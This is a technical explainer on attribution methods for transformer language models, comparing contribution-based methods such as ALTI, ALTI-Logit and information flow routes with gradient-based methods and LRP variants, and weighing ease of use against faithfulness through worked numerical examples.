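# Attribution methods for transformer language models: ease of use against faithfulness

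## What attribution methods do and why the choice between them is hard

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input, or each part of the model itself, by how much it contributed to a particular output. For a language model, the parts of the input are words or pieces of words, and the parts of the model are the blocks of computation between the input and the predicted word. Researchers use the scores to trace errors and biases to their causes. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *DeltaTrace* that people who use language models to support their decisions need to know what information the models rely on. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers understand about how they do it.

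Attribution to inputs and components is different from two related meanings of "attribution", which *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes. One is finding a source that supports what a model wrote, and the other is finding the training data that led the model to write it.

### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First, the attention block adds information from the current and earlier positions. Each of its several attention heads computes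 a weight for each of those positions, multiplies the vectors there by a learned matrix, and sums the results in proportion to the weights. The feed-forward block then adds a vector that it computes from the current position alone.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

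Write *x* for the starting vector at the final position, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for what the attention blocks of *n* layers add there, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ for what the feed-forward blocks add, and *u* for the learned vector of some candidate token. Leaving aside a normalisation step,

logit = *u* · (*x* + *a*₁ + *f*₁ + *a*₂ + *f*₂ + … + *a*ₙ + *f*ₙ).

The logit is therefore a sum with one term per block, plus one for the starting vector, but these terms cover only direct effects, not a block's full importance. The vector *a*₁ also changes the input to every later block, and those blocks respond nonlinearly. Even inside a single attention head, the attention weight multiplies the vector it weighs, and both depend on the text. Suppose that, compared with some blank input, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5 and one entry of the vector rises from 0 to 4. Their product rises from 0 to 2, but either change alone would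 have left it at 0. Liang and colleagues split the credit for such an interaction equally between the two. Other methods treat the weight as a fixed number and give the vector all the credit. Arithmetic cannot determine which is right, and much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from choices like this.

A forward pass runs the model from tokens to logits. A backward pass works from a chosen output back towards the input and computes gradients, which measure how fast the output would change with a tiny change in each number along the way. Model training uses both kinds of pass, and they are the natural unit for measuring how much compute an attribution method needs.

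### Scores for inputs and scores for components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines input attribution and component attribution for a model *f* with components *c*₁ to *c*_m and an input *x* with features *x*₁ to *x*_d. Input attribution, which the paper calls "feature attribution", scores each feature for its influence on the output *f*(*x*). Component attribution does the same for each component, which may be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer.

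Input attribution and component attribution use overlapping techniques to answer different questions. Researchers often use the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" because a competent model continues it with "Mary". Input attribution estimates how far that prediction depended on the word "Mary", on the second "John", or on "store". Component attribution estimates which heads carried the name to the end of the sentence and which blocks contributed nothing. A method could rank the words correctly and still credit the wrong heads, so *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests the two separately, masking highly ranked input tokens in one set of experiments and highly ranked model components in another.

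The scores also depend on which output they explain. This could be the logit of "Mary", the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", or the probability of a whole written answer. The words "gave a drink to" make almost any name likely, so they may contribute heavily to the logit of "Mary" but hardly at all to the difference between the two logits. If two methods score those words differently, they may be explaining different quantities.

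### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Attribution scores are plausible if they match what a person would expect to matter, and faithful if they match what the output actually depends on.

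*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a plausible explanation of a model's answer can differ from the real one. Asked "Where is Paris located?", a model should answer "France", and most readers would expect that answer to come from "Paris" and "located". But a model that has learned to associate the sentence pattern with countries may also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", a question with no answer. To measure the effect, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on synthetic data in which every subject area had its own sentence pattern. The models gave the right completion in 92 to 94% of cases with the wording used in training, and still gave it in 90 to 93% when antonyms replaced key words. When the pattern came from a different subject area, accuracy fell to between 40 and 51%.

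For a model like this, a high score on "located" would be plausible but unfaithful with respect to the word's meaning. The claim is limited to meaning because the swap leaves a word of the same grammatical kind in the same place. Deleting "located" would break the pattern and might well change the answer. How much a word counts depends partly on what the sentence is compared with, and attribution methods make that comparison in different ways.

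In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They warn that nobody can assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since a person who already understood the model would not need one. They also doubt that any method will always be faithful, because every explanation is an approximation. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and establishing whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

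### Three families of methods

Contribution-based methods split a vector inside the transformer into the terms that sum to it and score each term by its share, using numbers already computed in the forward pass. Gradient-based methods run a backward pass and score each token or component by how sensitive the output is to small changes in it. Perturbation-based methods remove or replace part of the input or model, run the model again and measure how much the output changes.

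All three kinds of method involve a trade-off. Methods that divide up the logit treat some parts of the model as constant or linear (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*). Gradients avoid that simplification, but they describe how the logit would change, not how the model computed its current value. Perturbations measure a real change in the output, but each alteration requires at least one extra run, and the altered inputs may be unlike anything the model was trained on.

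The boundaries between types of method are blurry, and names vary from paper to paper. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit backward through the network by fixed sharing rules. The 2024 primer lists it among the gradient methods, while Arras and colleagues group it with ALTI-Logit, a contribution-based method.

### Why Ferrando and Voita chose ALTI

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) traces the important connections behind any single prediction of a language model. It treats the model's computation as a graph. The nodes are the vectors at each position after each block, and the edges are the operations that link them: attention from one position to another, feed-forward blocks, and the residual connection that carries a vector upward unchanged. The algorithm starts from the top vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. It keeps the incoming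 edges whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves down to the nodes at the other end of those edges, and repeats until there are no more edges to follow. The connections it finds therefore depend on which attribution method is used to score the edges.

Ferrando and Voita decided against activation patching, the usual tool for this. Activation patching is a perturbation-based method that replaces an internal activation with its value on another input and measures the effect. A researcher must first write suitable templates and contrasting inputs by hand, and every patch requires its own forward pass. Later parts of the model may also compensate for the change, which hides the effect.

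Ferrando and Voita turned instead to ALTI, a contribution-based method from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. ALTI gives a summand more credit the closer it lies to the total vector. They explain the choice in one sentence, citing ALTI's "simplicity, ease of implementation, and demonstrated effectiveness in practical applications". Their example is detecting hallucinations in machine translation, which are translations with content unrelated to the source sentence.

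A rule's simplicity has some bearing on trust. Anyone can check a short formula, and ALTI's leaves little to adjust. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one, so the user has to pick the reference. Arras and colleagues object that without a known right answer the user has no criterion for picking it. But a formula may also be short because it omits something important. ALTI's rule compares vectors with their sum and does not depend on which token the model goes on to predict, so a summand could lie close to the total and contribute very little to the logit being explained.

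An attribution method is easy to implement if it takes little of the researcher's time and little compute. This matters because we can learn nothing about a large model from a method that takes too much compute to run on it, however faithful the method might be in principle. But ease of implementation isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a method with short, fast code can still produce wrong scores.

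ALTI's record in applications comes closest to evidence about the scores themselves. Ferrando and Voita cite three studies: Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*; Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*; and *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023). These studies used ALTI+, a version of ALTI for translation models, to judge how far a translation drew on its source. The 2022 study, for example, added up the contributions of all source tokens to each translated token and averaged the totals over the sentence, which gives one number per translation. *Information Flow Routes* works with a different kind of model and needs a separate score for every edge to decide which edges to keep. An average can be informative even when many of the individual scores are inaccurate. The record also doesn't show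 that ALTI beat its closest rival, because the 2022 study set aside an LRP-based alternative on the ground that it took more computation.

More generally, a method can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see the highlights learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A hallucination detector is a much less contrived case, but its scores can also correlate with errors without describing what the output depends on.

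None of the three reasons is direct evidence that ALTI's scores are faithful in their new role. The 2022 paper that introduced ALTI did test its scores for faithfulness by deleting words from the input. But those tests covered input tokens in BERT-type classifiers, with scores combined across all layers, whereas Ferrando and Voita used only the rule for connected nodes. Their own paper also compares the resulting routes with sets of attention heads that earlier researchers had found by patching. That comparison is much more directly relevant to the new use than the translation studies are.

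### What could count as evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is a measurement of how much compute a method uses. It is relevant to ease of use, the second of Ferrando and Voita's reasons, but not to faithfulness. Theory can show that a method's scores must have some property, such as adding up to the quantity explained, or that no method of a certain type can answer a certain question. However, a guaranteed property may not be the one a user needs.

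Deletion tests remove the tokens with the highest scores and record how fast the output changes. They directly test whether the output depends on those tokens, but they do so on damaged text, and comparisons may be unfair when methods spread their scores differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes adjusting the scores so that each method leaves the same expected amount of information in place, which suggests that researchers have not yet settled how to make such comparisons.

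Another approach tests attribution methods on tasks where the right answer is known. In English the verb agrees with its subject, so Arras and colleagues check whether a method gives its highest scores to the subject when a model chooses between "is" and "are". Jacovi and Goldberg would object, because they reject labels supplied by people as a test of faithfulness. Such labels show what a model ought to rely on, but the model may get the verb right for some other reason. The objection is weaker the more certain we can be that the model uses the subject.

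Tests that intervene inside the model most closely match the aim of *Information Flow Routes*. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses such interventions to compare methods for finding circuits, including information flow routes. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a task. The test keeps the circuit that a method has picked out and replaces the activations everywhere else with their values on a counterfactual input, a matched input that changes the detail under study. If the circuit is good, the model's behaviour should barely change. The results depend on the choice of counterfactual input, because that choice largely defines the task. Ferrando and Voita had already criticised patching for this dependence.

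The last kind of evidence, use in applications, shows whether the scores help with a practical task. This may be enough for someone who only wants to flag bad translations. Someone who wants to know which attention heads produced an answer also needs the other kinds of evidence, and the different kinds may not all favour the same method.

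## How contribution-based scores are computed

The residual stream is a sum of block outputs, and each attention block's output is itself a sum over tokens and heads. Contribution-based methods all split these vectors in much the same way, but differ in how they score the parts and combine scores from different layers.

### Splitting the output of an attention block

Write *x*ⱼ for the vector at position *j* as it enters the block, and *α*ⱼₕ for the weight that attention head *h* gives it. The head's learned matrix has two parts: a value matrix *V*ₕ, which the head applies before the weighted sum, and an output matrix *O*ₕ, which it applies afterwards. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. The head's output is therefore a sum with one vector per source token:

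*z*ⱼₕ = *α*ⱼₕ · *x*ⱼ *V*ₕ *O*ₕ.

The block's output is the sum of these vectors over all tokens and heads, and the residual connection then adds the position's earlier vector. For example, GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so at the last token of the 14-token prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", each attention block sums 168 vectors (12 heads × 14 tokens), and the residual connection adds the earlier vector.

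The normalisation step makes it harder to split the output into contributions from each token. It subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned number. The division causes the difficulty, because the standard deviation depends on all of the vector's components together. This is true both for GPT-2, which normalises the vectors before they enter the block, and for BERT, which normalises the sum that comes out. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, kept the standard deviation at its forward-pass value. Each summand then passes through the normalisation step separately, and the results still add up to the true output, apart from learned constants that belong to no token.

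The sum is exact for the given text, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the text changed. If every entry of a vector halved, the real normalisation step would cancel the change, whereas the version with a constant standard deviation would halve its output. The split also holds the attention weights constant, so a word that matters only because it directs a head's attention to another word gets no credit. Arras and colleagues point out that layer-wise relevance propagation makes the same two simplifications in its standard form for transformers.

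### Scoring the summands

The simplest score for a source token is its attention weight, but a large weight may multiply a very short vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that this happens systematically in BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weights on separator tokens and the lengths of the vectors they multiply, so larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens the correlation was only −0.06. They proposed scoring each token by the length of its weighted vector instead.

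Ferrando and colleagues raised two objections to length when they introduced ALTI in 2022. Length ignores direction, although the summands point in very different directions from one another, especially in the early layers. The usual Euclidean length also squares every entry, and transformer vectors have a few entries with disproportionately large values, which then dominate the score. ALTI measures how close each summand lies to the total, and it uses the L1 norm, written ‖·‖₁, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries without squaring them. For a total *y* and a summand *z*,

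proximity(*z*, *y*) = max(0, ‖*y*‖₁ − ‖*z* − *y*‖₁).

Each summand's share is its proximity divided by the sum of all proximities. Shares are never negative and add up to 1. Ferrando and colleagues write that they "expect" closer vectors to contribute more. They rely on experiments to support the rule, which they do not derive from any definition of a contribution.

An example with two-dimensional vectors shows what the rule measures. Let *z*₁ = (3, 1), *z*₂ = (1, 1) and *z*₃ = (0, −1), so *y* = (4, 1) and ‖*y*‖₁ = 5. The last two rows of the table give each summand's direct contribution to a logit, which is the dot product of the summand and the output token's learned vector *u*.

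| | *z*₁ = (3, 1) | *z*₂ = (1, 1) | *z*₃ = (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from *y* | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Proximity to *y* | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| ALTI share | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Share by Euclidean length | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| Contribution to the logit if *u* = (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution to the logit if *u* = (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |

If an output token's logit depends only on the second coordinate, *z*₁ and *z*₂ contribute equally to it. ALTI still gives *z*₁ twice the share of *z*₂, because *z*₁ also supplies most of the first coordinate, which has no effect on this token. If the logit depends only on the first coordinate, *z*₁ contributes three times as much as *z*₂. The ALTI shares are the same in both cases because the formula does not include *u*.

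The rule also fails to show when a vector lowers a token's logit. For the first of these tokens, *z*₃ brings the logit down from 2 to 1, but ALTI gives it a share of zero. Scoring by length gives *z*₃ a share of 18%, with no sign to show that it lowers the logit.

We can see why by looking at the proximity before the cut-off at zero. If no entry of a summand overshoots the matching entry of the total, this quantity is the sum of the sizes of the summand's entries, counted as positive where they agree in sign with the total and as negative where they disagree. For the three vectors it comes to 4, 2 and −1, which add up to 5, the size of *y*. The third value is negative because *z*₃ opposes the total, and the cut-off removes that information. The calculation also shows that ALTI weights every coordinate equally, whereas the logit of a real output token weights some coordinates much more than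 others.

A summand also loses credit when it overshoots the total. A vector equal to 2*y* points in the same direction as the total *y*, but its proximity is zero because it is as far from *y* as the origin is. A summand can overshoot only when others cancel part of it, so ALTI's shares are hardest to interpret where large contributions cancel each other out.

Liang and colleagues argue that attribution should distinguish words that support a response from words that oppose it. Their example pairs a question about "the author of the play" with a passage that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. Their method, DeltaTrace, produces positive and negative scores that add up to the change in the response's log-probability when the chosen words are masked. Users can therefore sum the scores over a sentence or a passage and still know what the total means,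 whereas a sum of ALTI shares has no such interpretation in terms of the output.

### Combining layers: attention rollout and ALTI

These scores describe a single layer. By the middle of the network, the vector at the position of "Mary" also contains information from other words, so a high share for that position doesn't necessarily mean a high share for the word "Mary". Researchers need a way to trace the shares back to the input.

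Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple one called attention rollout. It averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix *W* whose rows are the receiving positions and whose columns are the source positions. To allow for the residual connection, it mixes this matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix *I*:

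*A* = 0.5 *W* + 0.5 *I*.

The method then multiplies the matrices of all the layers together. Each entry of the resulting matrix is the sum of the weights of all paths from an input token to a final position, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

As an example, take a model with two tokens and two layers, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the second position always divides its attention equally between the two tokens, the formula gives it 0.25 from the first token and 0.75 from itself at each layer. After two layers, the first token's share at the second position is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4375. The first term is the path where the first token's information moves to the second position in the upper layer, and the second term is the path where it moves in the lower layer.

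Rollout did much better than raw attention in Abnar and Zuidema's main test. They trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each input word in turn with an unknown-word marker to see how much the prediction changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention scores from the last layer and 0.71 with rollout scores. On a sentiment model, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and only 0.13 for rollout. They warned that rollout makes "many simplifying assumptions".

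One of those assumptions is the equal split between attention and the residual connection. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it in 2021 by measuring how much of each attention block's output came from other tokens and how much from the position's own earlier vector. In BERT-base, the share from other tokens was 97% judged by attention weights alone and about 49% under rollout's equal split. It fell to 19% when they measured the lengths of the actual vectors and included the residual connection and normalisation. In RoBERTa-base, the same measurement gave 16%. Rollout therefore seems to greatly overstate how fast information mixes in these models. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout only as a description of how attention passes information between positions, not of how the model's vectors change.

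Rollout is also biased towards early tokens in models that generate text from left to right, as most current language models do. In the two-token example, the first position can receive information only from itself, so the first token's share at the second position grows with every layer. After 12 layers it reaches 1 − 0.75¹², or about 97%, even though the second position divided its attention equally between the two positions in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema foresaw this bias but tested rollout only on models without the left-to-right restriction. They recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying rollout to left-to-right models.

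ALTI multiplies matrices across layers as rollout does, but changes what goes into them. For each pair of positions, it adds up the vectors from all the heads, includes the residual vector when the two positions are the same, and computes the share with the proximity rule. The shares in layer *l* form a matrix *C*ₗ, and the product *C*ₗ · … · *C*₂ · *C*₁ gives the scores for the input tokens. This replaces rollout's fixed equal split with one that depends on the vectors.

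Multiplying the matrices causes problems that better shares at each layer cannot fix. In a left-to-right model, credit still drifts towards the first token, though more slowly if the residual connection has a larger share. Because no share is negative, a token that helps a prediction along one path and harms it along another gets credit for both. The matrices also leave out the feed-forward blocks, which do not move information between positions but can amplify one part of a vector and suppress another.

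ALTI's final scores measure how much each input token contributes to a vector at the top of the network. Ferrando and colleagues list as a limitation that ALTI does not account for the classifier that turns this vector into an answer, so it cannot explain each possible answer separately. For example, a sentiment model's "positive" and "negative" outputs have the same ALTI scores.

### ALTI-Logit: adding the output token

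A year later, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) addressed this with ALTI-Logit in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. The method writes the logit as a sum with one term for each attention and feed-forward block, then splits each attention term by source position. If *t*ⱼ is the total vector that a block brings in from position *j*, that position's contribution to the logit is *u* · *t*ⱼ. The contribution can be negative, and it depends on the output token. For the vectors in the table and *u* = (0, 1), the contributions are 1, 1 and −1.

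The source positions in a middle layer already contain a mixture of words, so the method then uses ALTI's matrix product for the layers below to divide each contribution among the input tokens. In Ferrando and colleagues' example, the model is predicting "time", and the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 to that word's logit. According to ALTI, "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The method repeats this for every layer and adds up the results.

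ALTI-Logit can also explain why the model gave one token a higher logit than another, by subtracting the second token's scores from the first's. Without the step that divides contributions among input tokens, it can show what individual heads do. When GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names, some heads in its late layers take information from the correct name's position and raise that name's logit, while others take information from the same position and lower that logit. An unsigned score could show that both kinds of head use information from the name, but not that they have opposite effects.

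The improvement applies only to the last step. For earlier steps, ALTI-Logit still relies on ALTI's shares, which are never negative and do not depend on the output token. Suppose that *y* = (4, 1) is the vector at some middle position, and that a later head copies its second coordinate into the logit. The position contributes 1 in total. ALTI-Logit gives 2/3 of this to the source of *z*₁, 1/3 to the source of *z*₂ and nothing to the source of *z*₃. The correct division would be 1, 1 and −1, as it was when the same vectors contributed to the logit directly. Checking the total would not reveal the error, because the scores still add up to 1.

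Feed-forward blocks limit ALTI-Logit in a different way. The method calculates how much each block adds to the logit at the final position, but doesn't trace that amount back to the input tokens. In the restatement by Arras and colleagues, the input tokens' scores add up to the logit only if we include a separate term for every feed-forward block. Of the methods they compare, only ALTI-Logit doesn't trace contributions back through these blocks.

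These untraced terms can carry information that came from the text. Ferrando and colleagues found a unit in one of GPT-2's feed-forward blocks that raises the logits of singular nouns and lowers those of plural nouns after "this" or "that". After "William described this", for example, it promotes "movie" over "movies" because of the word "this", but ALTI-Logit attributes the contribution to the block. According to the 2024 primer by Ferrando and colleagues, later researchers have tried approximating feed-forward blocks as linear, which would let them express the whole logit as a sum over input tokens.

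### Information flow routes: keeping the strongest connections

Information flow routes apply ALTI's proximity rule at each node but do not multiply the shares across layers. Ferrando and Voita's algorithm works down from the top vector and keeps every connection whose share exceeds a threshold *τ*. At a feed-forward block, it scores two vectors, the block's output and the vector that entered the block. At an attention block, it scores each vector *z*ⱼₕ and the residual vector separately. It then drops the scores below *τ*, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and sums over the heads to get one score for each pair of positions.

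Scoring the heads separately shows which heads a prediction used, but it also changes the numbers. Suppose that *z*₂ and *z*₃ in the table came from the same word through two different heads. ALTI would first add them to get (1, 0), which has a proximity of 1 against 4 for *z*₁, so the word's share would be 1/5. Information flow routes use the same formula but score the two vectors separately and add the results, so with a low threshold the word gets 1/3 + 0 = 1/3.

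The same sensitivity to grouping affects comparisons between kinds of block. In the "Mary and John" sentence, the attention block's 168 vectors and the residual vector share a total of 1, so the average share is about 0.6%. A feed-forward block shares the total with only one other vector. Ferrando and Voita say that feed-forward blocks generally come out as more important than attention heads because the method splits up attention but leaves each feed-forward block whole. They suggest that users could set separate thresholds for the two, but they did not try this.

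The graph also depends on the choice of *τ*. Ferrando and Voita used 0.04 to draw the graph for a single prediction in GPT-2 Small, 0.03 to count how often its heads were active, and 0.01 for the larger Llama 2-7B. They give no general rule for choosing a value. Because the algorithm applies the threshold to each connection separately, it can keep a long route even if its combined weight is tiny. With *τ* at 0.04, it would keep a chain of five connections with shares of 0.05 each, although the product of those shares is about three in ten million. It would also discard twenty connections with shares of 0.03 each, although together they make up 60% of the vector. A graph of individually strong connections is easy to read, but it may leave out an effect spread over many heads.

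The output token also plays no part in the calculation. The algorithm starts from the vector at the final position, which is the same whichever logit we want to explain. The routes for "Mary" are therefore identical to the routes for "John", even though a researcher studying this sentence usually wants to know why the model predicted one name rather than the other. Information flow routes show which connections built up the vector from which the model computes all its logits. Ferrando and Voita present this as an advantage, since they can study any prediction without first choosing an alternative to compare it with. But the graph may include connections that had little to do with the choice of "Mary", and it doesn't distinguish connections that supported "Mary" from those that worked against it.

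Models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a further problem, because the routes for the answer may end at words the model wrote itself. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes information flow routes as measuring only direct contributions from input to answer. If a fact in the question affected the answer mainly by shaping the reasoning, the reasoning gets a high score and the fact a low one. A newer method, FlashTrace, continues the attribution back through a limited number of reasoning steps. *Tracing the Evidence* instead proposes adding up all direct and indirect paths.

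## How gradient-based and perturbation-based scores are computed

Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods measure how a chosen output *q*, such as the logit of "Mary", responds to a change. Their scores therefore depend on the output token from the start, unlike ALTI's shares.

### Gradient norm and gradient×input

A backward pass gives each input token a gradient *g*ᵢ, with one rate of change for each entry of the token's vector *x*ᵢ. The simplest score is the gradient's length:

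gradient norm = ‖*g*ᵢ‖.

A high score means a slight change to the token's vector could change the output a lot. The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the token supports or opposes the output.

Gradient×input multiplies each rate by the matching entry of the token's vector and adds up the results:

gradient×input = *g*ᵢ · *x*ᵢ.

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives each input's exact contribution in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. In any other model, it estimates how far the output would fall if we shrank the token's vector to zero, assuming the slope stayed the same all the way. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that the method therefore compares the token with an all-zero vector, although the user never chooses one.

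The slope often changes between the input's value and zero. In one of Shrikumar and colleagues' examples, a unit outputs 0 for inputs up to 10 and the excess over 10 for larger inputs. At an input of 9.9, gradient×input is 0. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is now 1, so the input gets a score of 10.1 and the unit's bias term gets −10.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradients give unreliable scores in transformers. Normalisation cancels any rescaling of its input vector, so the output has no slope in the direction of that vector, which is the slope that gradient×input measures. If we score the entries of the final residual-stream vector, just before the last normalisation, the scores add up to almost exactly zero whatever the logit is, so we can't read them as shares of the logit.

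### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with changing slopes by averaging them. The user picks a reference input *x*′, called the baseline, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂*q*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) d*α*.

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the input's distance from the baseline. For the unit with a threshold of 10 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 0 for the first 10 units of the path and 1 for the last 0.1. The score is therefore 0.1, which equals the unit's output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to *q*(*x*) − *q*(*x*′).

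A computer approximates the integral by computing the gradient at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding points if the two don't match. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) used only five points when they compared integrated gradients with other methods in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*.

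The baseline is harder to choose for text than for images. A black image is a real image with nothing in it, but no word has an all-zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero vector anyway, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The points between the baseline and the input aren't texts either, since they combine, say, half of the vector for "Mary" with half of the vector for "store". Integrated gradients has formal guarantees, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), these uniquely determine the method only once we have fixed the type of method and the path.

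### LRP and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the logit backward one layer at a time. At a linear layer, each input receives credit in proportion to what it contributed. If a unit computed 6 + (−2) = 4 and holds 4 units of credit, its inputs receive 6 and −2. If it holds only 2 units, they receive 3 and −1. In symbols, with *z*ᵢ for the inputs, *w*ᵢⱼ for the weights, *z*ⱼ for the outputs and *R* for the credit,

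*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ / *z*ⱼ) · *R*ⱼ.

The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to learned constants.

Other operations need their own rules. The activation function inside a feed-forward block has one input and one output, so LRP passes all the credit through it. This lets LRP trace credit through feed-forward blocks, where ALTI-Logit stops. For normalisation, Ali and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) explains that approximating the normalisation step by its slope at the actual input fails because a constant term absorbs about 99% of the credit.

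The two versions of LRP differ mainly in how they treat attention. When an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, Ali and colleagues treat the weight as a constant and give all 2 units of credit to the value, while AttnLRP gives 1 unit each to the weight and the value.

AttnLRP then passes the weight's credit further back. A head compares a query vector from the receiving position with a key vector from each source position, and a softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP applies gradient×input to the softmax and then divides the credit between queries and keys. A word can therefore get credit for directing a head's attention to another word. In the "Mary and John" sentence, the second "John" might matter because it turns a late head's attention away from "John" and towards "Mary", an effect that standard LRP would miss.

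The drawback of this extra reach is that the softmax doesn't preserve the total credit. Its outputs are positive even when all its inputs are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the credit to this built-in amount. For example, inputs of 1.1 and 0 for two source positions give weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the first weight holds 1 unit of credit, only 1.1 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.27, continues backward.

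The equal split assumes that both factors start at zero. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from Shapley values, which average over the orders in which the two factors could appear. But the weights in a head always add up to 1, so they can't all start at zero. If the weight started at 0.25 instead, as it would with attention spread evenly over four tokens, the same calculation would give 0.5 to the weight and 1.5 to the value.

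AttnLRP's scores also depend on how the model groups the factors in a product. Its rule gives each factor in a product of three a third of the credit, but if the model multiplies the first two factors and then multiplies the result by the third, applying the rule twice gives a quarter, a quarter and a half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that because of these product rules, AttnLRP can score two networks differently even if they compute the same function. *Revisiting LRP* separately objects that earlier versions of LRP for transformers left out the model's encoding of word positions, and so lost the credit that belonged to word order.

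We can compute LRP as gradient×input with some of the slopes changed. At a linear layer, LRP and ordinary gradient×input agree without any changes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) extends this to networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers need changes at the other steps, and Arras and colleagues proved that these changes reproduce the rules of both LRP and AttnLRP, with shorter code.

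| Step in the model | Gradient×input | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function *g* with input *z* | slope *g*′(*z*) | slope *g*(*z*)/*z* | slope *g*(*z*)/*z* |
| Standard deviation in normalisation | changes with the vector | constant | constant |
| Weight 0.5 × value 4 | 2 to each | 0 to weight, 2 to value | 1 to each |
| Softmax | ordinary slope | receives no credit | ordinary slope |

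The row for products shows another reason why plain gradient×input scores don't add up to the logit. The value's slope is 0.5 and the weight's slope is 4, so each factor gets a score of 2, and the two scores add up to twice the product. LRP avoids this double counting by setting the weight's slope to zero, and AttnLRP avoids it by halving both slopes.

### Explaining the difference between two logits

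Like ALTI-Logit, all of these methods can explain the difference between two logits, and the resulting scores are called contrastive. For gradient×input and erasure, a token's contrastive score is its score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

For gradient norm, we have to subtract one logit's gradient from the other's before we measure the length. Suppose a token's gradients for the two logits have equal length but point in opposite directions. Subtracting one length from the other would give the token a score of zero, even though changing it would have a large effect on the choice between the names.

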